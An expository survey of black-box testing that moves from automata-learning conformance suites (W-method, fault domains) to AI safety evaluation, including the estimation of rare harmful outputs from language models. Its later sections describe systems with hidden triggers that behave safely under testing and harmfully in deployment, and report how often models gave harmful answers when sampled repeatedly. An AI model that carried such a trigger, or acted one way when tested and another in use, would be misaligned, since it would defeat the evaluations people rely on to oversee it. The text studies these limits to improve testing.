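A teacher would reject the model with the counterexample cpcp, on which the turnstile takes a second coin and stays locked. Suppose the tester has no teacher and uses the earlier five tests, cccp, ccpp, cppp, pcpcp and ppp. The turnstile passes them all, so the tester stops with a model that agrees with every recorded output but has three states too few.

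One of the tester's mistakes is matching the node cp to the root. The tester does so because a push from cp gives "locked", which rules out the unlocked state. But cp is a third state, in which the turnstile is about to swallow a coin. The tester would have recorded the same outputs if cp had matched the root.

Running cpcp as a sixth test would prove, as before, that the turnstile has at least five states. The basis would grow from two nodes to five without further queries, and a few more queries would complete the correct model. But the tester has not yet tried twelve of the four-input sequences, and the recorded outputs give no reason to choose cpcp over the other eleven.

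## Checking the model when the system may have extra states

A tester who has learned a two-state model of the turnstile and has no teacher must choose further tests without knowing where the model is wrong. Engineers call this conformance testing. By Moore's theorem, no finite test suite exposes every wrong machine, so the tester first chooses a fault domain, a set of machines that they assume includes the system. A suite is complete for a fault domain if every machine in the domain that passes it behaves exactly like the model.

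The usual fault domain limits the number of states. A suite is k-complete if it exposes every wrong machine with at most k more states than the model. In the 1970s, Vasilevskii and Chow independently found what is now called the W-method, a general way to build such suites.

### Reach, step, identify

A test in the W-method has three parts. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, write the suite as P · I<sup>≤k+1</sup> · W, which means every combination of one sequence from each of these sets:

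- P contains a sequence that reaches each state of the model, including the empty sequence for the start state. For the turnstile, P contains the empty sequence and c.
- I<sup>≤k+1</sup> contains every sequence of at most k + 1 inputs. For k = 1, the turnstile has seven: the empty sequence, c, p, cc, cp, pc and pp.
- W contains enough sequences to tell every two states of the model apart. For the turnstile, a single push is enough.

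For the turnstile and k = 1, this gives 2 × 7 × 1 = 14 tests.

| Middle part | Test from the start state | Test after one coin |
|---|---|---|
| empty | p | cp |
| c | cp | ccp |
| p | pp | cpp |
| cc | ccp | cccp |
| cp | cpp | ccpp |
| pc | pcp | cpcp |
| pp | ppp | cppp |

Three tests appear twice, and five of the eleven different tests are just the beginnings of longer ones, so the tester only needs to run six: cccp, ccpp, cpcp, cppp, pcp and ppp. The cpcp test exposes the turnstile that swallows a coin, which the earlier five tests missed.

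### Why passing the suite is enough

Suppose a minimal model has n states, and a system with at most n + k states passes the whole suite. Kruger and colleagues set out a two-step proof that the model and the system are equivalent. They first show that the tests reach every state of the system, and then that every transition is correct.

The suite includes every sequence in P followed by every sequence in W. In the model, the sequences in P lead to n states, and the sequences in W distinguish every two of them. The system gave the same outputs as the model, so the sequences in P also lead it to n different states. These are the known states, and the system has at most k extra states. A shortest route from the start to any state of the system never visits a state twice. After the last known state on the route, it passes only through extra states, so it has at most k inputs left. The tester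 can therefore reach every state of the system with a short sequence, meaning one from P followed by at most k inputs.

Let w be one of these short sequences and a any input. The suite contains wa, so the system's output on a after w matches the model's. The tester can check the next state because some short sequence v leads the system to the same state as wa. The system's outputs on W are therefore the same after wa as after v. The system passed those tests, so the model's outputs on W are also the same after both. Since W separates any two different states of the model, the model must also be in the same state after wa as after v.

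So one can replace wa with v in both machines at once, add another input, and repeat the step. The suite has already checked the next output, however long the input sequence is.

### The price of extra states

The 55-state, 13-input model of the FreeBSD TCP server shows how fast the suite grows as k increases. For k = 2, the middle part can be any of 1 + 13 + 169 + 2,197 = 2,380 sequences. Running each one from each of the 55 states gives 130,900 sequences before the tester adds the identifying inputs. For k = 4, there are 402,234 middle parts and 22,122,870 sequences.

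W can multiply these numbers by up to 54. A tester can choose each sequence in W to separate states that the earlier sequences did not, so a 55-state model never needs more than 54 sequences. In the worst case, the suite for k = 4 has about 1.2 billion tests, which would take two weeks at a thousand a second and would still cover only systems with at most 59 states.

Later methods reduce the identifying part. In the Wp-method and the HSI-method, the tester uses sequences chosen for the state the model predicts, instead of running all of W every time. This can save many tests, but the middle part still grows exponentially with k, as expected from the combination lock.

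For a fixed k, the size of the suite grows only polynomially with the size of the model, but a small k is hard to justify. If the programmers of the TCP server used one yes-or-no variable that the model leaves out, the system might have 110 states instead of 55. The tester would then need k = 55 and more than 10<sup>64</sup> sequences. Vaandrager and Melse find it "somewhat surprising" that so much research has gone into such suites, since a black-box tester typically has no sensible basis for assuming that the system has only a few extra states. Frederick Hennie pointed out the exponential growth with k in 1964 and asked for tests that would stay practical when a fault adds many states.

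### Counting steps instead of states

Vaandrager and Melse respond to Hennie by changing the assumption. The system may have many extra states, but each one must lie within k inputs of a state that the tester reaches with a sequence from P. A programming mistake may create thousands of new states that are all within a few steps of normal operation.

The tests stay the same. The proof above uses the number of states only to show that P followed by at most k inputs reaches every state of the system. If the tester assumes this directly, the rest of the proof still holds, so the W-method has always given this stronger guarantee.

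For the TCP server and k = 2, the new fault domain contains machines with up to 9,309 states. The 55 known states have 55 × 13 = 715 outgoing transitions. The tester uses 54 of these to reach the known states other than the start, and each of the remaining 661 could lead to a new state. Each new state could lead to 13 more, which adds 661 × 13 = 8,593 states, for a total of 55 + 661 + 8,593 = 9,309. The table compares the two assumptions for the same suites.

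| k | Sequences before identifying inputs | Largest system with at most k extra states | Largest system with every state within k steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | 55 | 55 |
| 1 | 10,065 | 56 | 716 |
| 2 | 130,900 | 57 | 9,309 |
| 3 | 1,701,755 | 58 | 121,018 |
| 4 | 22,122,870 | 59 | 1,573,235 |

The suite also detects any machine in which two sequences from P lead to equivalent states, however large that machine is. In the turnstile example, a coin would then change nothing, and comparing a single push after a coin with a single push without one would reveal the fault. With these machines included, the new fault domain contains every machine with at most k extra states, so the tester loses no coverage by using it.

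The turnstile that swallows a coin has three extra states, so a tester who counts extra states needs k = 3 to be sure of exposing it. A tester who counts steps needs only k = 1, because each extra state is one input away from the start state or from the state after one coin. The turnstile has five states in total, which is the most this fault domain allows for k = 1 with two known states and two inputs.

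The guarantee depends on which sequences the tester puts in P. In another of Vaandrager and Melse's examples, a tester can reach all three states of a model by pressing a repeatedly or by pressing b repeatedly. A suite built on the b-sequences is complete for the machines whose states those sequences reach. But a faulty machine in which a and aa lead to the same state passes that suite, though it would fail one built on the a-sequences.

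### A saving that loses the guarantee

SPYH, a more efficient method, produces the five tests cccp, ccpp, cppp, pcpcp and ppp. Like the six tests of the W-method, they expose every wrong turnstile with up to three states, but they use 20 inputs instead of 22 and one fewer reset.

The saving comes from running pcpcp in place of both pcp and cpcp. In the correct turnstile, a push from the start state leads back to the start state, so cpcp should give the same outputs after a push as after a reset. This also holds for every machine with up to three states that passes the five tests, because any such machine is correct. But in the five-state machine, the first push leads to a different locked state, from which the turnstile never swallows a coin.

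Vaandrager and Melse prove that the W, Wp and HSI methods all provide the wider guarantee, and show by counterexample that SPYH and two related methods, H and SPY, do not. So two test suites can have the same guarantee for machines up to a given number of states but different guarantees for larger machines.

They also give a condition that a tester can check on the observation tree of any suite. Applied to the turnstile and k = 1, it has three parts:

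- The suite tries both inputs from the two known states and from every node one input beyond them.
- Every node two inputs beyond the known states is apart from one of the two known states.
- Whenever a node one input beyond the known states and a node two inputs beyond them match different known states, the suite also shows those two nodes to be apart.

The five SPYH tests fail the first part, because none of them begins with cpc. The six W-method tests meet all three parts.

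A computer can check the condition in time proportional to the square of the number of nodes. Vaandrager and Melse consider this practical for trees with a few thousand nodes, but their larger benchmarks produce trees with millions. The condition is also stricter than necessary, so a suite that fails it may still be complete.

### Faults outside the domain

The assumption about steps has the same limit as the assumption about states, because a fault can lie deeper than the tests reach. The turnstile that opens without payment when the first four inputs after a reset are all pushes has six states, only one more than the turnstile that swallows a coin. But the state in which it is about to open is three pushes from the start, and the turnstile passes all six W-method tests for k = 1.

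A six-digit combination lock has extra states that are even deeper. If the model is a dummy lock that never opens, the real lock's last state before opening is five correct digits from the start. A tester needs k = 5 to cover that state, and the test suite then includes all one million codes.

A suite can also expose faults outside its guarantee. The W-method suite for k = 2 contains pppp, so it exposes the turnstile that opens on the fourth push, although the guarantee covers that machine only when k is at least 3.

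Felix Hübner, Wen-ling Huang and Jan Peleska (2019) studied how often this happens with more realistic software. Vaandrager and Melse report that they took implementations of a ceiling speed monitor and an airbag controller and used an automatic procedure to introduce bugs systematically. Suites from the W and Wp methods detected significantly more bugs than conventional random testing, even when the faulty behaviour lay outside the fault domain. This is evidence that the suites are good tests even where their guarantee doesn't apply, at least for two control systems with artificial bugs. A tester can't use it to work out how likely a particular system is to contain a deeper fault.

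The experiments also didn't test the assumption about steps. Vaandrager and Melse suggest revisiting the experiments to count how many of the detected faults had too many states for the old fault domain but lay within k steps. They leave open how often real faulty systems meet their assumption for a small k.

### Leaving out inputs

The growth also depends on the number of inputs. Kruger and colleagues reduce this number by assuming that some inputs play no part in reaching the extra states.

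Their introductory example is a coffee machine with four inputs: a one-euro coin and buttons for coffee, espresso and tea. The tester's model has two states, and the espresso and tea buttons change nothing in either. For k = 2, there are 64 middle parts of three inputs, which gives 128 tests from the two states. Sixteen of these are the beginnings of other tests, so the tester has to run 112. If the tester leaves espresso and tea out of the middle part, only eight middle parts remain. These give 16 tests, four of which are the beginnings of others, so the tester has to run 12. Two coins followed by two presses of the coffee button reveal an error in the model, and the smaller suite still finds it.

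The twelve tests can miss other faults. If a machine gave free coffee after two presses of the tea button but otherwise behaved normally, it would pass all twelve because none of them uses that button, though the full suite would detect the fault.

Kruger and colleagues propose three ways to choose the inputs from the current model:

- Keep only inputs that, in at least one state, lead to a different state that the system can leave again. This suits systems in which most inputs cause an error or do nothing.
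- For each state, keep only the inputs that are still useful within a certain number of steps. In a network protocol, this drops the inputs for opening a connection once the connection is open.
- Divide the model into groups of closely connected states and keep together the inputs used within each group, such as entering a username and then a password.

Their full method restricts only the first k − 1 inputs of the middle part and allows any inputs for the last two. They prove that each suite is complete if the system has at most k extra states and the permitted inputs are enough to reach every extra state except those the system can never leave.

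A black-box tester can't check whether the system meets these conditions, so Kruger and colleagues combine the three restricted suites with the full one. Their program picks a suite for each test and increases a suite's weight whenever that suite produces a counterexample. It ignores the weights in a fifth of its choices, so it keeps using the full suite. A wrong assumption therefore wastes tests but doesn't permanently exclude the test that would expose an error.

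They tested this on 23 models of components in ASML's chip-manufacturing machines, with 25 to 289 states and 10 to 177 inputs. Each method had 50 runs per model and a budget of 100 million input symbols per run. The combined method learned 12 of the models in at least 80% of its runs, whereas a standard randomised method did so for only three. On 38 smaller protocol models the improvement was slight. On randomly generated machines the two methods performed about equally, which makes sense because such machines have no phases or groups of related inputs to exploit.

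The researchers already had the correct models, so they could tell which runs had succeeded. A tester of a real black box would see only that the program had stopped finding counterexamples or had used up its budget.

### When the assumption is wrong

In *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, Kruger and colleagues go further by assuming that once a system outputs an error, it outputs only errors until the next reset. A tester can then end each test at the first error the model predicts. In a toy version of the TLS security protocol, this shortens seven tests from 18 inputs to 11. If the tester also knows exactly which sequences cause errors, only one test of two inputs remains.

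The shortened suites are still complete, but only for systems in which errors persist. A server could report a closed connection and then reopen it after a secret sequence of inputs. That server would be outside the fault domain, and a tester who always stopped at the first error would never see the connection reopen.

The researchers also measured what happens when a tester relies on a wrong description of the errors. They used 18 models of real TLS implementations and a learning method that skips every sequence the description rules out.

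| Description of the errors | Runs that ended with a wrong model |
|---|---|
| Written by hand from the official TLS specification | 0% |
| Correct description with four transitions altered | 55.6% |
| Inferred from a log of 10,000 random input sequences | 87.1% |

The description inferred from the log did worst, even though it came from the system's own behaviour. As with wrong advice, the tester never runs the query that could correct the mistake. Using doubtful knowledge to decide which tests to run first is safer than using it to decide which to leave out.

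### How soon two states show their difference

Another assumption limits how many inputs it takes to tell any two states apart. Radhakrishna, Lewchenko and colleagues (2018) used it in *DROIDSTAR* to learn the rules for calling Android components. For example, an app must prepare a media player before starting it, and a call in the wrong order usually fails immediately. In the documented model of the media player, a single input is enough to tell any two states apart.

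If any two inequivalent states of a system give different outputs on some sequence of at most b inputs, a tester can check each transition of a model separately. The tester tries every sequence of up to b inputs and compares the outputs from the state the system reaches with those from the state the model predicts. If all the outputs agree, the two states must be equivalent. The number of tests grows exponentially with b, but it doesn't depend on how many extra states the system might have.

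Radhakrishna and colleagues learned models of 16 Android classes, taking between 43 seconds and 72 minutes for each. The media player took the longest, and they estimate that it would have taken more than a year with the earlier limits on the number of states. They also found undocumented behaviour. If an app cancels a background task and starts it again before Android has confirmed the cancellation, the task never runs and Android reports no error.

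Designers of programming interfaces often make errors appear immediately, which is a good reason to expect a small b for such components. But in the turnstile that swallows a coin, the start state and the ordinary locked state give different outputs only after the four inputs cpcp, so a tester who assumed b = 1 would accept the two-state model.

Sometimes the tester can see which inputs are available as well as the outputs. A touch screen shows its available buttons, and a card reader's slot accepts no second card while it holds one. *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models* (Sachtleben and Peleska, 2021) gives a method for building complete test suites for such systems, even though their internal states stay hidden. In the best case, the suite grows only in proportion to the number of states in the model.

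### Beyond simple machines

Recent work extends complete suites to other types of system. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) covers machines whose inputs can carry data, and proves that testers can reuse suites designed for a finite set of inputs. The tester still has to assume a limit on the number of distinguishable states the system can reach. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders et al., 2026) extends the W-method to non-deterministic machines, in which an input can lead to several possible states, and to weighted machines, whose transitions carry numbers. It leaves the fault domain open instead of fixing a maximum number of states in advance, and connects this approach to Vaandrager and Melse's.

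*Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) identifies classes of system for which the W, Wp and HSI methods can produce incomplete suites. For these systems, the sequences that identify states must meet a stricter condition than telling every two states apart. A tester should therefore check that the theorem behind a suite covers the type of system being tested as well as its number of states.

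### Checking a single property

Often a tester doesn't need a complete model and only wants to know whether the system has one particular property. Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced a method for this in *Black Box Checking* (1999). Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2021), in *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications*, describe it as a loop:

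1. Learn a model from output queries.
2. Use a model checker, a program that examines all possible behaviour of a finite model, to look for an input sequence on which the model violates the property.
3. If there is one, run it on the system. If the system violates the property too, the tester has found a real fault and stops. Otherwise, the sequence is a counterexample to the model, and the tester returns to step 1.
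4. If the model has the property, test whether the model matches the system. A difference sends the tester back to step 1. If the tests find none, the tester concludes that the system has the property.

One property to check is that a push immediately after a coin always gives "free". The tester's first hypothesis about the turnstile had one state and never opened, so it violates this property on cp. The real turnstile opens when the tester runs cp on it. The error is therefore in the model, and the tester has obtained the counterexample cp without a teacher or a search.

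The next hypothesis has two states and satisfies the property, so the model checker finds no counterexample to run on the system. The conclusion now depends on step 4. If the system is the turnstile that swallows a coin and the tester uses the five SPYH tests, they will wrongly conclude that every paying visitor gets through. If they use the six W-method tests, they will find cpcp, which shows that the model is wrong and that the system violates the property.

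A report that the property holds is therefore only as reliable as the test suite. Step 4 also takes the most time when each test requires simulating a physical system. Shijubo and colleagues reduce the number of times the tester reaches it by also checking a stricter version of the property, such as one with a shorter deadline. The model is more likely to violate the stricter version, which gives the tester another sequence to run and another chance to correct the model before reaching step 4. On a model of a car's automatic transmission, this made the method up to 66% faster.

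The worst case remains even if the tester checks only one property. For example, "this device never opens" is a single property, but it is just as hard to check when the device is a combination lock.

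## Spending a limited number of queries

In the worst case, a complete suite for the TCP server has about 1.2 billion tests, and it still covers only systems with at most four extra states. A tester who can run only 3,000 tests has to settle for a weaker claim, and can estimate how often the system goes wrong instead of determining whether it ever does. A few thousand random tests may be enough for that estimate, however many states the system has.

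### What a clean run shows

Suppose a fault appears on a fraction ε of the inputs a system receives, and the tester draws m test inputs independently from the same distribution. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − ε, so all m tests miss it with probability (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>. For m = 3,000, this is just under 5% when ε = 0.001, and lower when ε is larger. A run of 3,000 tests without a fault therefore bounds the fault rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence.

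*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that ln(1/η)/ε tests are enough to hit a fault of rate ε with probability at least 1 − η. For a rate of 0.1%, that is 2,996 tests at 95% confidence and 4,606 at 99%. Higher confidence requires only moderately more tests, but each tenfold reduction in the fault rate requires ten times as many.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the fault rate (95% confidence) | Faults this allows in a million uses |
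|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The number of states doesn't appear in the formula. The tester doesn't need a fault domain or a model of the system, and doesn't need to assume a limit on its memory. But the tester learns only about an average over a distribution of inputs, not about any particular input.

To work out how likely a device is to be faulty after a clean run, the tester has to know how common faults were to begin with. A 95% confidence level therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the fault rate is below 0.1%. Suppose that 99 of every 100 devices from a factory have a fault rate of exactly 0.1% and the last has no fault. About five of the 99 faulty devices will pass 3,000 tests by luck, along with the good one, so a device that passes them all still has about an 83% chance of being faulty.

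The choice of distribution matters even more. The turnstile that swallows a coin goes wrong only on sequences that begin with cpcp. If the tester chooses each input at random, with coin and push equally likely, one sequence in sixteen begins this way, and 47 tests expose the fault with 95% probability. But if the test sequences come from a site where a guard pushes the bar after every reset to check that it's locked, the first push takes the turnstile to the states in which it works correctly. The fault rate is then zero, and even a million tests would all pass. At another site, where the first two visitors each morning both pay, the second always loses a coin.

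### Replacing the teacher with random tests

A tester learning a model can use the same calculation in place of an equivalence query, an idea that Kruger and colleagues credit to Angluin. The tester runs random input sequences and accepts the hypothesis if none is a counterexample.

The resulting model is "probably approximately correct", which means that, with probability at least 1 − η, it disagrees with the system on at most a fraction ε of the sequences in the distribution.

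The sample has to grow from one hypothesis to the next. Each sample has some chance of missing the differences in a bad hypothesis, and over many rounds these chances add up. Angluin's solution is to allow the first sample a failure probability of η/2, the second η/4, the third η/8 and so on, so that the total stays below η. The sample for the i-th hypothesis then needs

(ln(1/η) + i · ln 2) / ε

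sequences, rounded up. For ε = 0.001 and η = 0.05, this is 3,689 sequences for the first hypothesis, 4,383 for the second and 9,928 for the tenth. Learning the 55-state TCP server takes at most 55 hypotheses, so the tester needs at most about 1.23 million random sequences, and usually far fewer, because each search stops at the first counterexample. A tester who knew in advance that there would be at most 55 hypotheses could divide η equally between them. Each sample would then need 7,004 sequences, about 385,000 in all.

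Both totals are much smaller than the 22 million sequences that the W-method needs for k = 4, even without counting the identifying inputs. However, the W-method suite rules out every error in systems with at most four extra states. A system that passes Angluin's test may have any number of extra states, and the model may be wrong about all of them if the random sequences rarely reach them.

For example, a dummy that never opens differs from a real combination lock on one in a million random six-digit codes. The dummy is an excellent model of the lock by Angluin's standard, even though it would fail to open every day when the owner entered the right code.

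### Worst machines and typical machines

Random testing is a poor way to open a combination lock. If the lock has a million possible codes, a tester needs about three million random tries to have a 95% chance of finding the right one, because many tries repeat earlier codes. Working through the list takes at most one million tries.

Most machines are nothing like this. Take a machine with two inputs and a million states, built by choosing each state's answer ("yes" or "no") and the destination of each transition uniformly at random. There are 63 sequences of at most five inputs, including the empty one. Two states agree on all 63 if they give the same answer and each input takes both to the same next state. The probability of this is 1 in 2 × 10<sup>12</sup>, and agreement in any other way is far less likely. There are only about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> pairs of states, so in most such machines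 no pair agrees on all 63, and sequences of at most five inputs are enough to tell any two states apart.

Boris Trakhtenbrot and Yakov Barzdin proved in the 1970s that almost all finite-state machines are easy to identify from sequences whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks* (1993), Yoav Freund, Michael Kearns and colleagues showed that random outputs usually let a tester learn a machine efficiently from one long random walk, without resets, even if an adversary arranges the transitions.

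The lock matters to testers even though random machines rarely resemble it, because real systems aren't random. People design passwords, error handling and rarely used modes so that most inputs don't reach them. The theorems about random machines show that a large number of states doesn't by itself make a system hard to test. The difficulty comes from states that few inputs reach or distinguish, and a tester can't see from the outside how many of these a system has.

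When a complete test suite is too large to run in full, a common approach is to draw tests from it at random. Kruger and colleagues point out that first removing the tests that can't reveal a difference makes each draw more likely to find one. In their coffee machine example, if exactly one test in each suite exposed the error, a single draw would find it with a probability of 1 in 112 from the full suite and 1 in 12 from the reduced one.

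In the ZULU competition, which David Combe, Colin de la Higuera and Jean-Christophe Janodet organised in 2010, entrants had to learn hidden machines with yes-or-no outputs from a capped number of output queries and no equivalence queries. The organisers scored each final model by the share of new sequences it classified correctly, so an entrant could do well without finding every state. Falk Howar, Bernhard Steffen and Maik Merten won. They recorded which transitions they had already tested and used further queries to test the others, instead of restarting the search for counterexamples after each new hypothesis.

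### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava's preprint covers systems that are tested on one distribution of inputs and used on another. The system has a hidden switch that certain inputs, called trigger inputs, turn on. Trigger inputs make up at most a fraction ε of the test distribution but at least a fraction δ of the inputs in use. On every other input, the system behaves exactly like a safe one. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its developers rarely test in snow, but that a buyer in a snowy region drives through snow on nearly every trip.

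Let L be the difference between the average loss on trigger inputs and on other inputs, where losses run from 0 to 1. The unsafe system's risk in use then differs from the safe system's by at least δL. Srivastava considers a passive tester, who draws m random inputs from the test distribution and then estimates the risk in use. For at least one of the two systems, the expected error of this estimate is at least

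(δL/4)(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>

With probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, no test hits the trigger, and the tester sees the same outputs from both systems. The tester must then give the same estimate for both. Since the true risks are at least δL apart, the average error over the two systems is at least δL/2. This bound is twice as large as Srivastava's, whose proof loses a factor of two by first turning the estimate into a yes-or-no decision.

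Suppose that triggers make up half the inputs in use but only one in 100,000 test inputs, and that every trigger causes the maximum loss. A tester who runs 10,000 tests will see no trigger about 90% of the time. The risk is either 0 or 0.5, and the expected error is at least 0.11 by Srivastava's formula and at least 0.23 by the direct argument.

The result is correct, but it assumes the tester keeps drawing inputs from the wrong distribution. If the tester could sample the inputs that occur in use, half of them would be triggers, and ten tests would include no trigger only about one time in a thousand. The bound also doesn't apply to a tester who thinks to test the car in snow.

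### A weaker bound for testers who choose their inputs

An adaptive tester chooses each query freely, using the answers to earlier ones. Srivastava's bound for this case uses a trigger with no pattern to discover. A hash function assigns every input a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with numbers below ε form the trigger. However the tester chooses, each new query hits the trigger with probability ε. The bound on the error is now

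(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the numbers above, this is about 0.000002, roughly fifty thousand times smaller than the passive bound. The formula contains ε where the earlier one had δ because a randomly scattered trigger is, on average, as rare in use as in tests. The unsafe system's extra risk is therefore about 0.00001, so a tester who ran no tests and reported no extra risk would be wrong by only that amount.

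So the adaptive bound doesn't show that a tester who chooses inputs well can miss a large risk. Srivastava acknowledges this, and says that a trigger can be much more common in use than in tests, but only as a "computational phenomenon". The corresponding theorem assumes that whoever supplies the inputs in use has a cryptographic key for producing triggers. The tester can't feasibly produce them without that key.

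For a tester with a limited number of queries, however, a combination lock can produce the large gap without any cryptography. Suppose that a device is either a dummy or a lock with a random six-digit code, that opening is the harmful event, and that everyone who uses the device knows the code and enters it. If the device is a lock, 10,000 queries have only a 1% chance of finding the code, even if the tester chooses them adaptively. If they don't find it, the tester can't tell whether the device is a dummy, with a risk of 0, or a lock, with a risk of 1. The gap arises because the users know the code and the tester doesn't.

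How much this matters for a real system depends on whether it has such a trigger. Srivastava notes that the bounds concern worst-case constructions and don't imply that typical trained models contain anything similar. How close the best tester can come to these bounds is also an open question. The preprint needs careful reading too, because partway through a proof about testers who can inspect a system's insides, Srivastava finds that a stated constant is too small and replaces it.

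### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

In a clean run, every passed test counts the same, but some systems show how close they came to failing. A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing the next word or piece of a word, usually at random according to probabilities it has computed, so it can answer the same question harmlessly a thousand times and harmfully once. The earlier theorems assumed a deterministic system, which would give the same answer if the question were repeated after a reset.

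Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a tester can miss by taking only one answer to each request. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models, without using tricks to get around safety training. For each request, they first took one answer with the model always choosing its most probable next word, then sampled 10,000 random answers.

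| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model classified the answers as harmful or harmless, so its mistakes affect the percentages. Across 10,000 answers, even a small rate of false alarms could matter. Still, one harmless answer to each question is weak evidence that the next answer will be harmless.

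*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this randomness to predict failures. It defines a question's elicitation probability as the probability that the question produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most questions, and much of the risk comes from the few where it is highest. The method extrapolates how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of questions increases.

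Suppose one question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, and one in 1,000 has at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. A tenfold increase in questions has shrunk the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same factor. One question in 10,000 should then reach 10<sup>−2.67</sup>, or about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should reach 10<sup>−1.78</sup>, or about 1.7%. The tester can make this forecast after 1,000 questions, probably without having seen a failure.

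Jones and colleagues transform the ten highest values so that this pattern becomes linear, then fit a straight line to them. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the far ends of very different distributions take one of only three shapes. The method assumes one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

The method was tested on questions asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used a sample of 900 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the values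 instead of only the highest, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a tester can calculate only if the system provides its output probabilities. A tester who sees only text has to estimate each elicitation probability by asking the same question many times. Jones and colleagues did this for one model with at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions, or at least a million answers in total. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

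### What the forecasts assume

Jones and colleagues assume that questions in the test and in use come from the same distribution. They didn't study changes in that distribution, and they note that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their questions to the model. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the test, whereas popular models answer billions a day.

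Even rewording requests can change their distribution. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the most effective rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. They also used 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so both parts came from the same distribution and probably included different versions of the same requests.

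The forecasts therefore don't refute Srivastava's passive bound, because they assume there is no mismatch, and the bound depends on one. They also need near misses to extrapolate from. Srivastava's system provides none, since it behaves exactly like a safe one on every input outside the trigger, just as a combination lock stays fully shut when someone enters only five correct digits. But the bound doesn't show that failures in real models are this well hidden, and the experiments with repeated answers suggest that many failures do leave traces. A tester who sees a trend can use it, but the absence of one is compatible with both a safe system and a well-hidden trigger.

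### Estimating rarer events from the inside

Testers who can see inside the system can estimate much smaller probabilities. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied very small language models with one to four layers, made deterministic so that only the input was random. They tried to estimate the probability that a random input would lead the model to choose a particular next word or piece of a word. They established the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight input distributions. The methods being tested could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these outputs even once.

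One approach is importance sampling, in which the tester draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the difference. If an input is a thousand times as likely under the new distribution as under the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, to find a suitable distribution.

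Their other approach estimates the probability without searching for a failing input. They recorded the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns n records into n<sup>2</sup> artificial ones, and the tester counts how many would produce the rare output. Importance sampling was more accurate in their experiments, but it depends on finding inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton point out that it is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output of the hash function SHA-256, although the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

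*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated Wu and Hilton's comparison on the same small models and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events. A tester could easily mistake a zero estimate for evidence of safety. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust the estimates before scoring them, but a tester wouldn't have those probabilities in practice.

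Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, an event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the program keeps the internal values that are closest to producing the rare output, copies them and varies the copies. These estimates were usually closer to the truth than those from recombined records, which tended to be too high, especially for the rarest events. But the recombined records did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. A tester who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real danger may therefore prefer to recombine records.

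Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. They altered a model's internal values to make harmful answers more common and then corrected for the change. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

None of this helps a strict black-box tester, who has neither gradients nor internal values. When the distribution of inputs in use is unknown, Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every possible input at least a small probability. A trigger would then be extremely rare but not absent, and a good enough estimator could detect it. So far, the evidence for estimates at these probabilities comes from models with at most four layers that output a single word or piece of a word.

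### Choosing between random, targeted and adaptive queries

Random queries are the right choice when the tester can sample the inputs the system will receive in use and needs to estimate how often it fails. The tester should choose the sample size beforehand, based on the acceptable failure rate. If even one failure in a million uses would be too many, 3,000 tests without a failure provide almost no evidence that the system is reliable enough.

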